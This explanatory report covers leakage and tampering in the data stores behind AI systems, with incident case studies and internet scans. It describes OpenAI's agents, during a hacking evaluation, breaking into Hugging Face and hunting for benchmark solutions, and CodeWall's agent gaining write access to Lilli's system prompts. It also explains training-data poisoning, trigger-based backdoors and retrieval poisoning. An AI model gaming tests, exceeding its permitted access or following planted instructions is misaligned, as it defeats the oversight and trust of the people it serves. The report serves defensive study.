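# Data leakage and data manipulation in the storage systems that feed AI models

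## The data stores behind an AI system, and how they leak or are altered

AI models like those behind chatbots depend on stored data at two stages. Developers first train a model by running large amounts of text or images through a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. Later, when people use the model, the software around it often looks up information in files and databases and passes it to the model with the user's question. Any system that keeps data for either purpose is a data store. Examples include file storage, databases, sites where people share datasets, log archives and the saved memory of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating other software).

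Data in such a store leaks when people who should not have access can read it. It is manipulated when someone inserts, alters or deletes records without authority or by deception. Official definitions of data security cover both. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies in four countries, defines data security as protection against "unauthorized discovery, access, use, modification, and/or destruction". The agencies add that an AI model derives its decision rules from data, so whoever can manipulate the data can manipulate the rules.

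### An insurer's claims assistant

Suppose an insurer has an assistant that answers questions about claims for customers and claims staff. This is plausible, since EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, found that nearly two-thirds of the 347 insurers it surveyed in 25 countries already used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

The insurer, like most, started from an outside provider's model. Respondents told EIOPA that they rely heavily on such providers, either buying finished products or building on pretrained models. In pretraining, the provider trains a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text, much of it copied from the public web. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens. That is more text than anyone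 could read, and the insurer never sees any of it.

The insurer's own data is first stored in a bucket, a named container of files in a cloud storage service. People and programs reach a bucket over the internet with permissions that its owner sets. The insurer's bucket holds claim letters and the medical reports and photographs that came with them. Other software copies material out of the bucket, and the model never reads from it directly.

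Some of that material went into a fine-tuning file. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, more selective dataset to shift its weights towards a particular task or style. The insurer's data team and a contractor wrote 50,000 examples, each pairing a customer's question with an approved reply. The model provider trains on the file twice a year.

The third store is a vector database. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image, computed so that similar items have nearby lists. For example, the embedding of "a storm took off my roof tiles" is close to that of "wind damage to the house", even though the two phrases share no words. One common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|) for two lists a and b, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. A vector database stores embeddings and returns those nearest to a query.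 The insurer's database holds 200,000 passages cut from policy wordings, the claims handbook and the letters in the bucket. Wanger (2026) explains in *VectorSmuggle* that these databases store the source text and other details next to the embeddings, so a thief may be able to read the text without decoding anything. The embeddings are also small enough to copy onto a phone. With a model that produces 3,072 numbers per passage, one of those Wanger tested, all 200,000 take up about 2.5 gigabytes at four bytes a number.

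The assistant uses this database through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant stored passages and gives them to the language model with the user's question. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers, divides the process into three stages. Indexing cleans the documents, cuts them into passages and computes an embedding for each. Retrieval computes an embedding of the user's question and finds the closest passages. In generation, the model writes an answer from the fetched text and what it learned in training. Of the insurers in EIOPA's survey, 38% use RAG, 21% use fine-tuning and 27% use neither, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). The invented insurer uses both, so its system is slightly more elaborate than most.

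The last store is an archive of user chats, with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that users leave. Companies can have a legitimate reason to keep one. According to *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026), logging prompts and outputs is one of insurers' main governance efforts and gives them an audit trail.

| Store | Who can read it | Who can write to it | When a model consumes it |
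|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket of claim letters | Claims staff, administrators, copying software | The same, plus any claimant who uploads a letter | Only after software has copied the material onward |
| Fine-tuning file | Data team, contractor, model provider | Data team, contractor | At each training run, twice a year |
| Vector database | Administrators, the assistant's own account | Administrators, indexing software | At every question |
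| Archive of user chats | Auditors, analysts | Every user, by typing or voting | When staff pick chats for the next fine-tuning file |

Some of the people in the third column are not on the insurer's staff. A claimant writes to the bucket by sending a letter, and the indexing software may copy that letter into the vector database overnight. A customer who votes on answers is, in effect, labelling future training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user who could only send prompts and vote on answers could change what a model later stated as fact.

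Large AI developers also use stored chats as training data. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reviewed the privacy policies of six US companies as of May 2025. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The policies cover consumer chatbots, so they apply when a claims handler pastes a medical report into a personal account. The insurer's contract with its provider determines what happens to chats with the insurer's own assistant.

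### Read access and write access

Leaking data requires read access and manipulating it requires write access, and different people often hold the two. The claimant who uploads a letter can add to the bucket without being able to open anyone else's file, while an auditor with a read-only account can open files but not change them. Once a stranger has copied the claim letters, the insurer cannot undo the leak by changing settings. Copying also leaves the bucket unchanged, so only an access log, if the insurer keeps one, records it. An altered record differs from the original, and the insurer can find and restore it if somebody kept a clean copy and a hash of the original data. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data that changes if any part of the data changes.

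People can also read the database indirectly, through the assistant. The assistant's account can search all 200,000 passages, and whatever it fetches may appear in an answer. A customer without a database password can therefore read parts of the database by asking questions, unless the software filters passages according to who is asking. Storing only the embeddings would not fully solve this. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) found that attackers can sometimes turn embeddings back into text. A model can also reproduce pieces of its training data, so a fine-tuning file may leak through the model even if nobody outside the project opens it.

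Bodea and colleagues also split the risks into leakage and manipulation, but they sort by whether somebody is attacking, so their "adversarial manipulation" includes attacks whose whole purpose is to extract data. Sorting by read and write is more useful for anyone who has to set permissions. Bodea and colleagues note that many papers discuss leakage without stating which leak should be prevented, which anyone filling in a permissions table like the one above has to specify.

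In machine learning, "data leakage" also has an older, unrelated meaning, which is the presence of test data in the training data. If 500 of the insurer's test questions were also in its fine-tuning file, the assistant would score well on them from memory, and the score would mislead anyone who relied on it. NSA and its partners advise keeping training, development and evaluation sets free of overlap to avoid this problem. This kind of leakage is a measurement error, and it can occur even if no outsider has ever accessed the data store.

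### Training stores and inference stores

The effect of a manipulated record depends on when the model uses it. NIST distinguishes attackers who control training data from those who control "resources", the documents and web pages that a model takes in at inference, when it is in use.

Suppose someone changes a rule in the claims handbook so that customers have three days to report storm damage instead of thirty. In the vector database, an inference store, the change takes effect when the next customer asks about storms and lasts until staff correct the passage. In the fine-tuning file, the same false rule has no effect until the next training run. Any influence it then has is spread across the weights, so deleting the line from the file does not change the trained model. NIST describes the exact remedy as retraining from scratch or from a checkpoint (a saved earlier state of the model).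 Approximate methods adjust the weights to cancel a record's influence. They need less computation than retraining but give a weaker guarantee that the influence is gone.

Data poisoning is the manipulation of training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. One bad line among 50,000 may well have no effect, but an attacker can succeed with a small number of samples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) puts the number at about 250 documents, whatever the size of the dataset. The poisoning may plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, phrase or other pattern. The insurer could then test its assistant on thousands of ordinary questions and see nothing wrong.

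The counterpart for inference stores is retrieval poisoning, in which an attacker plants records in a searched database so that the software retrieves them and they influence the model's answer without changing its weights. A planted passage can state something false or contain an instruction. The model may follow the instruction because, as NIST points out, a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart.

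Being able to delete the record helps the defender, but less than it seems to, because the assistant's wrong answers about storm damage stay in the chat archive after staff have fixed the handbook passage. If somebody later picks those chats as fine-tuning examples, the false rule ends up in the model's weights. NSA and its partners therefore want user feedback to meet the same security standards as training data.

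### Three ways in

The most familiar way to alter stored data is through direct write access. An outsider steals a password or an access key, or finds a storage bucket that its owner left open to changes, and edits the records. Wanger compared seven widely used vector databases and found that most have login controls and encrypted connections, but none has a built-in check for whether stored embeddings have changed. An operator can build such a check around the database, but without one, an edit from a valid account looks like routine maintenance.

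An attacker can also poison an upstream source without touching the insurer's systems, then rely on the insurer or its provider to copy the altered data in. The source might be a web page, a public dataset, a contractor's batch of examples or a claim letter. Hashes help much less here. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from several countries' agencies carried by New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ), cautions that a matching hash proves only that the copy equals what the source published. A record altered before publication therefore passes. Detecting the change requires provenance, a record of where data came from and what was done to it, ideally signed to prevent forgery.

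There is less agreement on how exposed each training stage is to upstream poisoning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, treat pretraining as the exposed stage, since anyone can post on the web, and regard the data for later stages as "usually privately curated and safe". *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), however, describes organisations that collect their fine-tuning examples from crowdworkers and open-source contributors and struggle to vet them. Both are probably accurate about different organisations. The invented insurer, with its contractor and its recycled chats, is closer to those in the second paper.

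Insiders can leak or alter data without stealing a key or poisoning a source. Bodea and colleagues observe that many organisations may let employees open every stored document, whether or not they do technical work, and sometimes let them edit the documents too. Access logs are a weak defence because they show permitted people doing permitted things, and signatures are no better if the insider holds the signing key. Access rights can also be uneven in ways that an organisation chart doesn't show. Wanger considers an engineer who cannot open the source documents but can write to the software that indexes them and read the database backups. Insiders also cause plenty of harm without malice, as when an employee mislabels a document and the assistant stops finding it. Such mistakes fall outside the definition of manipulation but give the customer the same wrong answer.

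### What each kind of evidence can show

Incident reports show that a leak or manipulation has happened outside a laboratory. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because victims discover only some incidents and publish fewer, and nobody notices a manipulation that works as intended. Scans and measurements of deployed systems provide counts, such as the number of databases that accept connections without a password on a given day, but they usually cannot show whether anyone with bad intentions has connected.

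Controlled experiments can show cause and effect. Researchers train two models that differ only in the manipulated records, or query a database with and without those records. They commonly report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker intended. The results may not hold for other models, data or attackers. Hillel and colleagues, for instance, trained models of about 7 billion weights, far smaller than the largest commercial ones, so applying their findings to those larger models requires further justification.

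A mathematical result covers every case that meets its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, but it does not establish whether the insurer's own bucket meets those assumptions. Proofs are also scarce where they would help most. NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the strongest security proofs, which hold however much computing power an attacker has, and that developers therefore adopt many defences because they appear to work. Tests of these defences measure how far they reduce known attacks and how much they slow the system or lower its accuracy. Failing a test is stronger evidence than passing one, because the next attacker can design around a defence that passed.

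Surveys record what organisations believe about themselves, and an insurer cannot report a poisoned file that it has not found. NCSC-NZ cites one survey in which most organisations reported AI-related data leaks, but that figure depends heavily on what respondents counted as a leak and on who chose to answer. Official guidance and law show what authorities recommend or require. Evidence on whether anyone complies, and whether compliance helps, has to come from the scans and the tests.

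## Incidents: what accidents and intruders have reached

Five well-documented incidents between 2023 and 2026 involved AI systems' data stores. In each, unauthorized people or programs read data, and in at least three they could also write data, or appear to have been able to. None of the five included a confirmed change to the data that a model learns from or looks up, although one led to a confirmed change to something else.

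### Microsoft's shared models, 2020 to 2023

Microsoft's AI research division gave away image-recognition models through GitHub, a site for sharing code. The GitHub page held the code and a link to the model files, which were in a storage account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A storage account can contain many buckets. The link included a shared access signature (SAS) token, making it a signed web address that works without a login. Whoever creates a token chooses whether it opens one file, one bucket or the whole account, whether it allows writing as well as reading, and when it expires.

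A link from Microsoft's researchers gave access to their whole storage account. The security company Wiz found the link in June 2023 while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the account held 38 terabytes of private data besides the models, including backups of two employees' workstations. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

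The token also gave its holders full control, so any reader of the GitHub page could have deleted or replaced files. The page had instructions for other researchers to download a model file and load it into a program. The file's format used pickle, a Python tool for saving data, and a pickle file can run commands on the computer that opens it. An attacker who replaced the file could therefore have taken over the computers of people who trusted Microsoft's page, without having to train a model with a backdoor.

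Wiz showed that outsiders could replace files but did not report that anyone had. How well Microsoft could have checked for replacements depends on what it had logged. The link was public from 20 July 2020 to 24 June 2023. Its token should have expired in October 2021, but a day later someone extended it to 2051. Azure records individual uses of a token only if the owner has turned on logging for that storage account, which costs extra. Without those logs, the owner has aggregate figures for up to 93 days, less than a tenth of the time the link was public. Comparing the files with clean copies would reveal a replacement that was still in place, but not one that an attacker had reversed.

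Microsoft's administrators had little chance of noticing the token, because users generate such tokens on their own computers, Azure keeps no list of them, and the account still looks private in its settings. The invented insurer would run the same risk if its data team sent the contractor a link to the fine-tuning file and the token in that link gave access to the whole storage account.

### McKinsey's assistant Lilli, 2026

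The consulting firm McKinsey built an assistant called Lilli for its more than 43,000 employees. Like the insurer's assistant, Lilli answers questions by RAG, but on a larger scale, with more than 100,000 internal documents. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, directed its AI agent at Lilli. The agent had no password, and CodeWall says no human steered it.

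CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the agent got in. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where Lilli's software accepted requests from other programs. Twenty-two of them did not require a login. One of these saved users' searches to a database and copied part of each request, unchecked, into a command in SQL, the language programs use to give databases instructions. An outsider could therefore insert their own commands, a flaw called SQL injection that is among the oldest in web software. CodeWall says that within two hours the agent could read and write the entire production database, the one employees were using.

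By CodeWall's count, the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages stored as plain text, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. It also found 3.68 million passages that Lilli's software had extracted from documents for retrieval, along with the locations of the original files. An intruder with that access would have had the equivalent of both the insurer's chat archive and its vector database.

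The same database held Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives with every user's question. They covered how to answer, how to cite sources and what to refuse. An attacker with write access could have changed the advice that all of McKinsey's consultants received by editing a few lines of text, without changing the model or releasing new software.

Several commentators, including Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* and a security director quoted by the technology news site The Stack, put the number of writable system prompts at 95. CodeWall, however, lists 95 configurations, which include both system prompts and model settings, among the things that the agent found beyond the database. It says separately that the prompts were in the database. CodeWall clearly says that prompts were writable, but the figure of 95 may include settings that were not prompts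 or were not writable.

CodeWall says that an attacker could have rewritten the prompts, but does not report that anyone did. It says that it kept its own access to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw. McKinsey fixed the endpoints on 2 March, the day after CodeWall wrote to it. According to the summary of McKinsey's reply in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412*, the firm confirmed the flaw but said that it had found no evidence of access to client data or confidential client information.

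The two accounts are partly compatible. A query can count 46.5 million messages without displaying any of them, so CodeWall could know the size of the archive without having read it. But CodeWall also says that its agent could read individual employees' search histories, and if it opened any that named a client, McKinsey's statement would be hard to sustain. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a sceptical commentary, describes the flaw as credible and the claimed scope as not fully evidenced. That seems right, because McKinsey confirmed the flaw, while the large numbers come from a company that was looking for customers.

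McKinsey's reply, at least as summarised, also covers only whether anyone read client data, not whether anyone changed a prompt. CodeWall asserts that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", which is too sweeping, because an operator can set a database to record every change. Whether that is true of Lilli depends on how McKinsey had set up its logging and how far back the logs went, since Lilli had been in use for more than two years when the agent found the flaw.

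### Hugging Face's dataset processing, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a site where people share datasets and models, which makes it an upstream source for companies like the insurer's model provider. Its software processes the shared datasets, and in July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to break in through that processing.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, identifies two weaknesses, one in a feature that lets a dataset include its own loading program and the other in how the software interpreted a dataset's configuration file. The intruders used these weaknesses to run code from a dataset on one of the machines that process data. From there they collected credentials and moved into several groups of internal servers over a weekend. The intruders were OpenAI's models, running as agents in an evaluation of their hacking ability, as reported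 in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) and elsewhere.

How the intruder got into Hugging Face matters to anyone who accepts files from outside. The harmful file attacked the software that handled it before any model was involved, and an intruder with permission to add one file to one store was then able to read many others. The insurer's permissions table treats a claimant's letter as something a model might eventually read, but a letter could also attack the software that handles it first.

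On 16 July Hugging Face reported that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. According to a fuller timeline released on 27 July and summarised in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents had accessed five customer datasets, one internal database, a small set of source-code repositories and a stored secret containing 136 keys. Judging by their names and contents, the five datasets appeared to be related to the problems and solutions of a benchmark (a standard test for AI models). OpenAI judged that the agents were looking for solutions to the test they were taking.

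The agents also obtained write permissions. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against the stores that held credentials and keys, but the agents had enough access elsewhere to make tampering a serious concern. According to the first disclosure, Hugging Face had "verified clean" the software packages and system images that it distributes, and had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and Spaces (applications that users host on the site). The second finding, which covers the training data that people download from Hugging Face, is weaker. It means that investigators looked for tampering and found no sign of it, whereas verifying a file normally means comparing it with a known good version.

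*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* added that the company had found no unauthorised software change that shipped and no database write from the machines it had examined. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover", between 9 and 13 July, which investigators reconstructed from the agent's logs on a code sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs). Such logs are unusually good evidence because they list what the intruder tried, not only what the victim noticed. But investigators had them only because the agents' software left them behind, and a careful human intruder would probably have deleted them.

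Hugging Face used language models to sort more than 17,000 recorded events and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, whereas nobody could have read that many events by hand in a few days. The commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. The speed helped, but confidence in the findings about what the intruders did depends partly on a model having sorted the events correctly.

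### 302.ai's chat logs, October 2026

302.ai is an aggregator, a service that offers access to many AI models in one place. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews found that one of 302.ai's storage buckets was open to the internet, so anyone could reach the files without stealing a key or exploiting a flaw. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the bucket held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information.

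*302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) gives the same total of 17.6 million files and also mentions business documents. Fadilpašić (2026) gives a slightly higher figure in the headline, *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*. The difference hardly matters because file counts are a poor measure of harm. Chat logs known to contain personal information made up less than 1% of the files, but a single log could hold a medical history or a password.

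The reported figures describe what outsiders could read but don't establish whether they could also write data. Tech Times UK reports that no malicious access was confirmed, which could mean that none occurred or that no one kept a record of it.

### Fireworks AI and its customers, October and November 2026

Fireworks AI runs openly available models for more than 10,000 customers, mostly companies that build products on them. It stores some of their data, including datasets, the weights of unfinished models and the keys their jobs need. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. On 24 October the attackers got in again, this time through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines, and ran their own program there, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

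Fireworks blamed a criminal group that steals access to language models and resells it, a practice called LLMjacking. By mid-November the company had not disclosed how the group got the first credentials.

Within a month, Fireworks changed its account of whether attackers had reached its customers' datasets. Its first bulletin admitted the theft of keys but reported no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). On 9 November, after hiring outside investigators, Fireworks said that the attackers had reached datasets and incomplete model weights in a limited number of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (Yang Liang, 2026), a Chinese summary of the update, describes the stolen material as fragments of datasets.

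The first bulletin may have been accurate when it appeared. Yang dates it to 9 October, two weeks before the second break-in, and KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026), a German report, attributes the dataset access to that break-in. David's account lists the datasets before discussing the second break-in, so the order of events is not entirely clear. Either way, a customer still relying on the October bulletin in November would have been misinformed.

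Three customers have described what the attackers reached through Fireworks, though David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion affected all three. On 7 October, an attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the vendor. The activity came from a permitted account, as an insider's would, and Uber's alerts did not go off. Uber cut the connection two days later, after the vendor reported the problem.

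Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, had sent users' AI chats to Fireworks for classification. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks reported access to a small set of data on 2 November, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted all its data at Fireworks on 4 November. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it handed over a dataset that contained real chat transcripts. The transcripts came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most had no label showing who had written them.

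Fireworks had promised Notion that it would not retain data. KIberblick quotes Notion's admission that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used." According to Yang's summary, Fireworks says that its model-running service keeps nothing by default and that it has no evidence of leaked prompts or outputs. Both statements could be true if the transcripts were in a stored dataset and the attackers never accessed live traffic, but users' chats leaked either way. The dataset of 8 November also shows that somebody still had a copy four days after Notion's deletion, perhaps because investigators had preserved one.

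The third customer, Cursor, makes a program for writing code with AI. It had given Fireworks a key to a bucket of agent traces, which are records of what its coding agents did in users' sessions. Cursor was allowed to train on these traces, so the bucket was a training store in the strict sense. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that the attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and copied data from the bucket. The attacker could not have used the key to poison the traces because the bucket was read-only.

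Some of the traces still contained passwords and keys. The attacker used these to get into several of the Cursor staff's online tools and found more credentials there. On 29 October, the attacker used one of those credentials to place altered copies of Anthropic's popular Claude Code extension in the cache from which Cursor's users download extensions. The copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received them.

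This is the only confirmed alteration in these cases, and the attacker altered software. No model learned from the cache or searched it. But the attack began with a leak from a training store. Read access can therefore be dangerous even when a bucket is read-only, since a few keys left in the text let an intruder write somewhere else.

### Why leaks are easier to confirm than alterations

| Store | Who is known to have read it without permission | Could they write to it? | Alteration of stored data |
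|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's storage account | Wiz's researchers | Yes | None reported |
| Lilli's database | CodeWall's agent | Yes, according to CodeWall | None reported |
| Hugging Face's internal systems | OpenAI's agents | They obtained some write permissions | None found on the machines examined |
| 302.ai's bucket | Cybernews's researchers | Not established | No malicious access confirmed |
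| Fireworks's customer data | A criminal group | Not established | None reported |
| Cursor's bucket of traces | An attacker with a key from Fireworks | No | None; the altered extension was in another system |

Data was read without authorisation in all six stores, but no change to training or retrieval data was confirmed. These counts don't show how often leaks or manipulations happen, because they depend on who gets into such stores and how the victims find out.

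Security researchers found three of the six incidents. They typically read enough to prove that a store is open and then stop, because overwriting a company's files would itself do harm and probably be a crime. They therefore confirm that data can be read, but writes remain hypothetical however many stores are writable. An outsider who finds an open bucket also usually cannot tell whether someone else has already changed it without a clean copy for comparison.

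The intruders in these cases had little reason to alter anything. OpenAI's agents were apparently after the solutions to a test, and the group behind the Fireworks break-ins sold access to models. That trade was busy in the autumn of 2026. In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted at least nine platforms for AI developers that disclosed incidents in October, and had added three more by 3 November. A thief who wants to resell keys gains nothing by editing a dataset and would risk drawing attention. A fraudster who wants the insurer to pay out on false claims does have a reason to alter data, but no such attacker appears in these cases. Such attackers may be rare, or they may not have been caught.

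Theft also tends to be noticed outside the store, because someone is billed when stolen keys are used. Greig cites investigators at Google who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Companies then have to notify the people affected, as Uber did through state attorneys general, which makes the case public. A changed passage in a claims handbook produces no charges, only a wrong answer, which may not be recognized as a sign of tampering because language models give wrong answers for many other reasons.

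Cursor's altered extension was easier to recognise, for reasons that seldom apply to training data. The marketplace from which Cursor had copied it still held the clean version, so the two could be compared. The extension was also a program that communicated with a server the attacker controlled, which left traces that users could search for. A false sentence among 50,000 fine-tuning examples does nothing visible, and there may be no authoritative version of the file to compare against.

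For these reasons, a statement that investigators found no evidence of tampering is only as informative as the search behind it. Suppose the insurer learns that an outsider could edit its handbook passages for a month. It estimates a probability p that the outsider changed something, and its investigators then search for changes and find none. If their search would have caught a change with probability d, the chance that one remains undiscovered is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). With p at 10%, a search that catches 95% of changes lowers the chance to about 0.6%. A search that catches only 30%, because the logs cover one week of the four, lowers it only to about 7%.

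Companies rarely publish enough for a reader to estimate d. Hugging Face came closest by disclosing how many actions it had recovered and limiting its finding about database writes to the machines it had examined. An operator that wants to make a stronger statement has to log changes and keep clean copies elsewhere before the intrusion. Microsoft, for example, could not create logs in June 2023 of what had happened in 2020.

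## Scans of exposed databases and public datasets

Incident reports cannot show how many other stores were open at the same time. Researchers estimate that number by scanning every machine or file of a certain kind and counting those with a problem. They have found hundreds of vector databases that strangers could read, and hundreds of thousands of working passwords and keys in public training data. Most of these counts need some correction before they apply to an organisation like the insurer.

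### How an internet-wide scan works

IPv4, the internet's older addressing system, has about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a researcher to try them all. The researcher's software tries to connect to each address on the port where the program of interest normally listens. Most addresses don't respond. The software uses the replies it does get to identify which program is running and often which version. It then sends a harmless request that a protected server would refuse without a password, such as a request for the names of the collections in a database, and counts the server as open if the request succeeds. Researchers can skip much of this work by looking up servers in Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet.

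The security company UpGuard (2025) surveyed Chroma, a popular open-source vector database, in April 2025. It found 1,170 internet-accessible Chroma databases, and 406 of them (35%) returned data without a password. The other 764 either required a login or were empty. Some of the empty databases may also have had no password, so the total share without one may have been higher than 35%.

The 1,170 also exclude every Chroma database that outsiders cannot reach, such as one that an insurer keeps on a private network. If there were nine such databases for each one that UpGuard reached, the 406 would be about 3.5% of the total. Nobody knows the real ratio, and download figures don't help much in estimating it, because automated systems download the same software repeatedly.

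The choice of denominator can also make a problem look nearly universal. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN, which sells private internet connections, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate. The count covers only endpoints that were already exposed, and an HTTP gate is only one way to require a login, so the figure does not show that 98% of AI systems have no password.

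### What the open Chroma databases held

UpGuard queried each open database for its contents and its list of collections to tell test installations from real ones. Most of the 406 belonged to people trying out the software and held little unique data, but some were clearly in use. About a third had five or more collections, and one had 4,315. Several servers held descriptions of flats and hotels for rent in and around India, which were probably already public on a website. Another contained customer-support chats that a company had apparently loaded to improve its chatbot. The most serious leak exposed personal information about people who make designs for Canva, a graphics service.

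Orca Security found medical records, biometric data and credentials in exposed databases from Chroma and two competitors, Weaviate and Milvus. This shows that some open vector databases hold very sensitive material, but not what proportion do.

Strangers could probably also write to most of the 406 databases, because Chroma lets anonymous visitors read and update records unless the operator turns on a login. UpGuard demonstrated how a visitor could delete correct documents and add misleading ones, which is enough to poison retrieval. It did not report that anyone had done this to the databases it surveyed, but it could hardly have detected such changes without clean copies for comparison.

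Later counts are higher, but they measure different things. Trend Micro (2025), another security company, reported more than 200 Chroma servers without authentication in July 2025. Its corporate security business, TrendAI, counted 2,500 exposed Chroma servers between September and December, according to FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed*. "Exposed" may mean only that a server answers, in which case the right comparison is with UpGuard's 1,170, and the number roughly doubled. Comparing the 2,500 with Trend Micro's 200 would instead suggest a twelvefold rise within months. If about a third of the 2,500 were open, as in UpGuard's survey, there would be nearly 900 open databases, though TrendAI's figure does not show whether the proportion held.

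Some growth is probably simply due to more people running AI software. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, reports that the scanning company Censys saw AI-related infrastructure on the open internet grow by 63% in nine months. Counts also vary between searches, as Trend Micro found when it looked for several such programs in November 2024. It thought its counts were probably too low because some servers were better hidden.

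### The Chroma flaw of 2026

*ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026) describes a flaw in Chroma that lets a stranger run programs on the server, even if it requires a login, and then read its keys and all the data on its disk. Some of the databases that UpGuard would have counted as locked may therefore be vulnerable.

Tonglet's employer, the security company HiddenLayer, used Shodan to find exposed Chroma databases and reported that 73% ran version 1.0.0 or later, the range in which the flaw exists. SecurityWeek overstated this finding when it reported that the flaw affects roughly 73% of internet-accessible deployments. Chroma has two servers, one written in Python and one in Rust, and only the Python server has the flaw. Chroma's ready-made installation packages have used the Rust server since version 1.0.0. The vulnerable share is therefore 73% multiplied by the fraction of those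 databases that use the Python server, which HiddenLayer did not report. If one in five used it, about 15% of exposed databases would be vulnerable.

It is unclear whether Chroma has fixed the flaw. Version 1.5.8 still had it when HiddenLayer published its findings in May 2026. Version 1.5.9 had come out shortly before, but Orca Security could not confirm whether it fully fixed the problem. HiddenLayer had tried to reach Chroma four times between February and April without a reply, and an independent researcher told SecurityWeek that Chroma had not answered a report from November 2025. Until a fix is confirmed, operators can protect themselves by using the Rust server or by allowing only trusted machines to connect to the Python server.

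### Decoys and an academic scan

Some of the servers in a scan are honeypots, which security researchers set up to imitate vulnerable systems and record attacks. A scanner that tests only whether a server answers without a password will count a honeypot as a leak.

In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) scanned for servers that use DICOM, the standard hospitals use to exchange X-rays and other medical images. These servers have much the same weakness as Chroma, though they are not specifically AI data stores. Logins are optional, many products come with them turned off, and an outsider may be able to add false records as well as copy real ones.

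The researchers scanned all IPv4 addresses three times in January 2026, because some clinic computers are on only during the day. They then removed honeypots, servers that sent malformed replies, and network telescopes, which are blocks of addresses that researchers use to observe unsolicited traffic. This reduced the apparent exposure by 39%, leaving 3,979 servers that accepted connections without a password or encryption. Reducing UpGuard's count of 406 by the same proportion would leave about 250. The correction for UpGuard's count could be smaller, because DICOM dates from 1993 and researchers have had far longer to build decoys for it than for the databases UpGuard counted. UpGuard also looked inside the databases, so it was less likely to mistake an empty decoy for a working system.

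Looking inside exposed servers raises ethical concerns. Yaben and colleagues only opened a connection and sent a test message, so they saw no patient records and cannot say how many of the 3,979 servers held real patients' images. An earlier DICOM study had retrieved patient records to find out, which Yaben and colleagues considered a serious ethical problem.

They repeated the scan in April and May, before and after notifying the people responsible. About half of the exposed servers showed no sign of maintenance over five months, and the notifications produced only a modest, short-term improvement. Decoys can therefore inflate a scan's total, while many of the genuine servers stay open for months.

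### Working keys in public datasets

Datasets published on purpose can still leak passwords and keys that the publisher never noticed. Truffle Security, which makes software for finding such credentials, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, 7.6 petabytes in 187 million files. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. The report is dated 1 June 2026 but mentions the break-in at Hugging Face that became public in July, so the company must have published or revised it later that summer.

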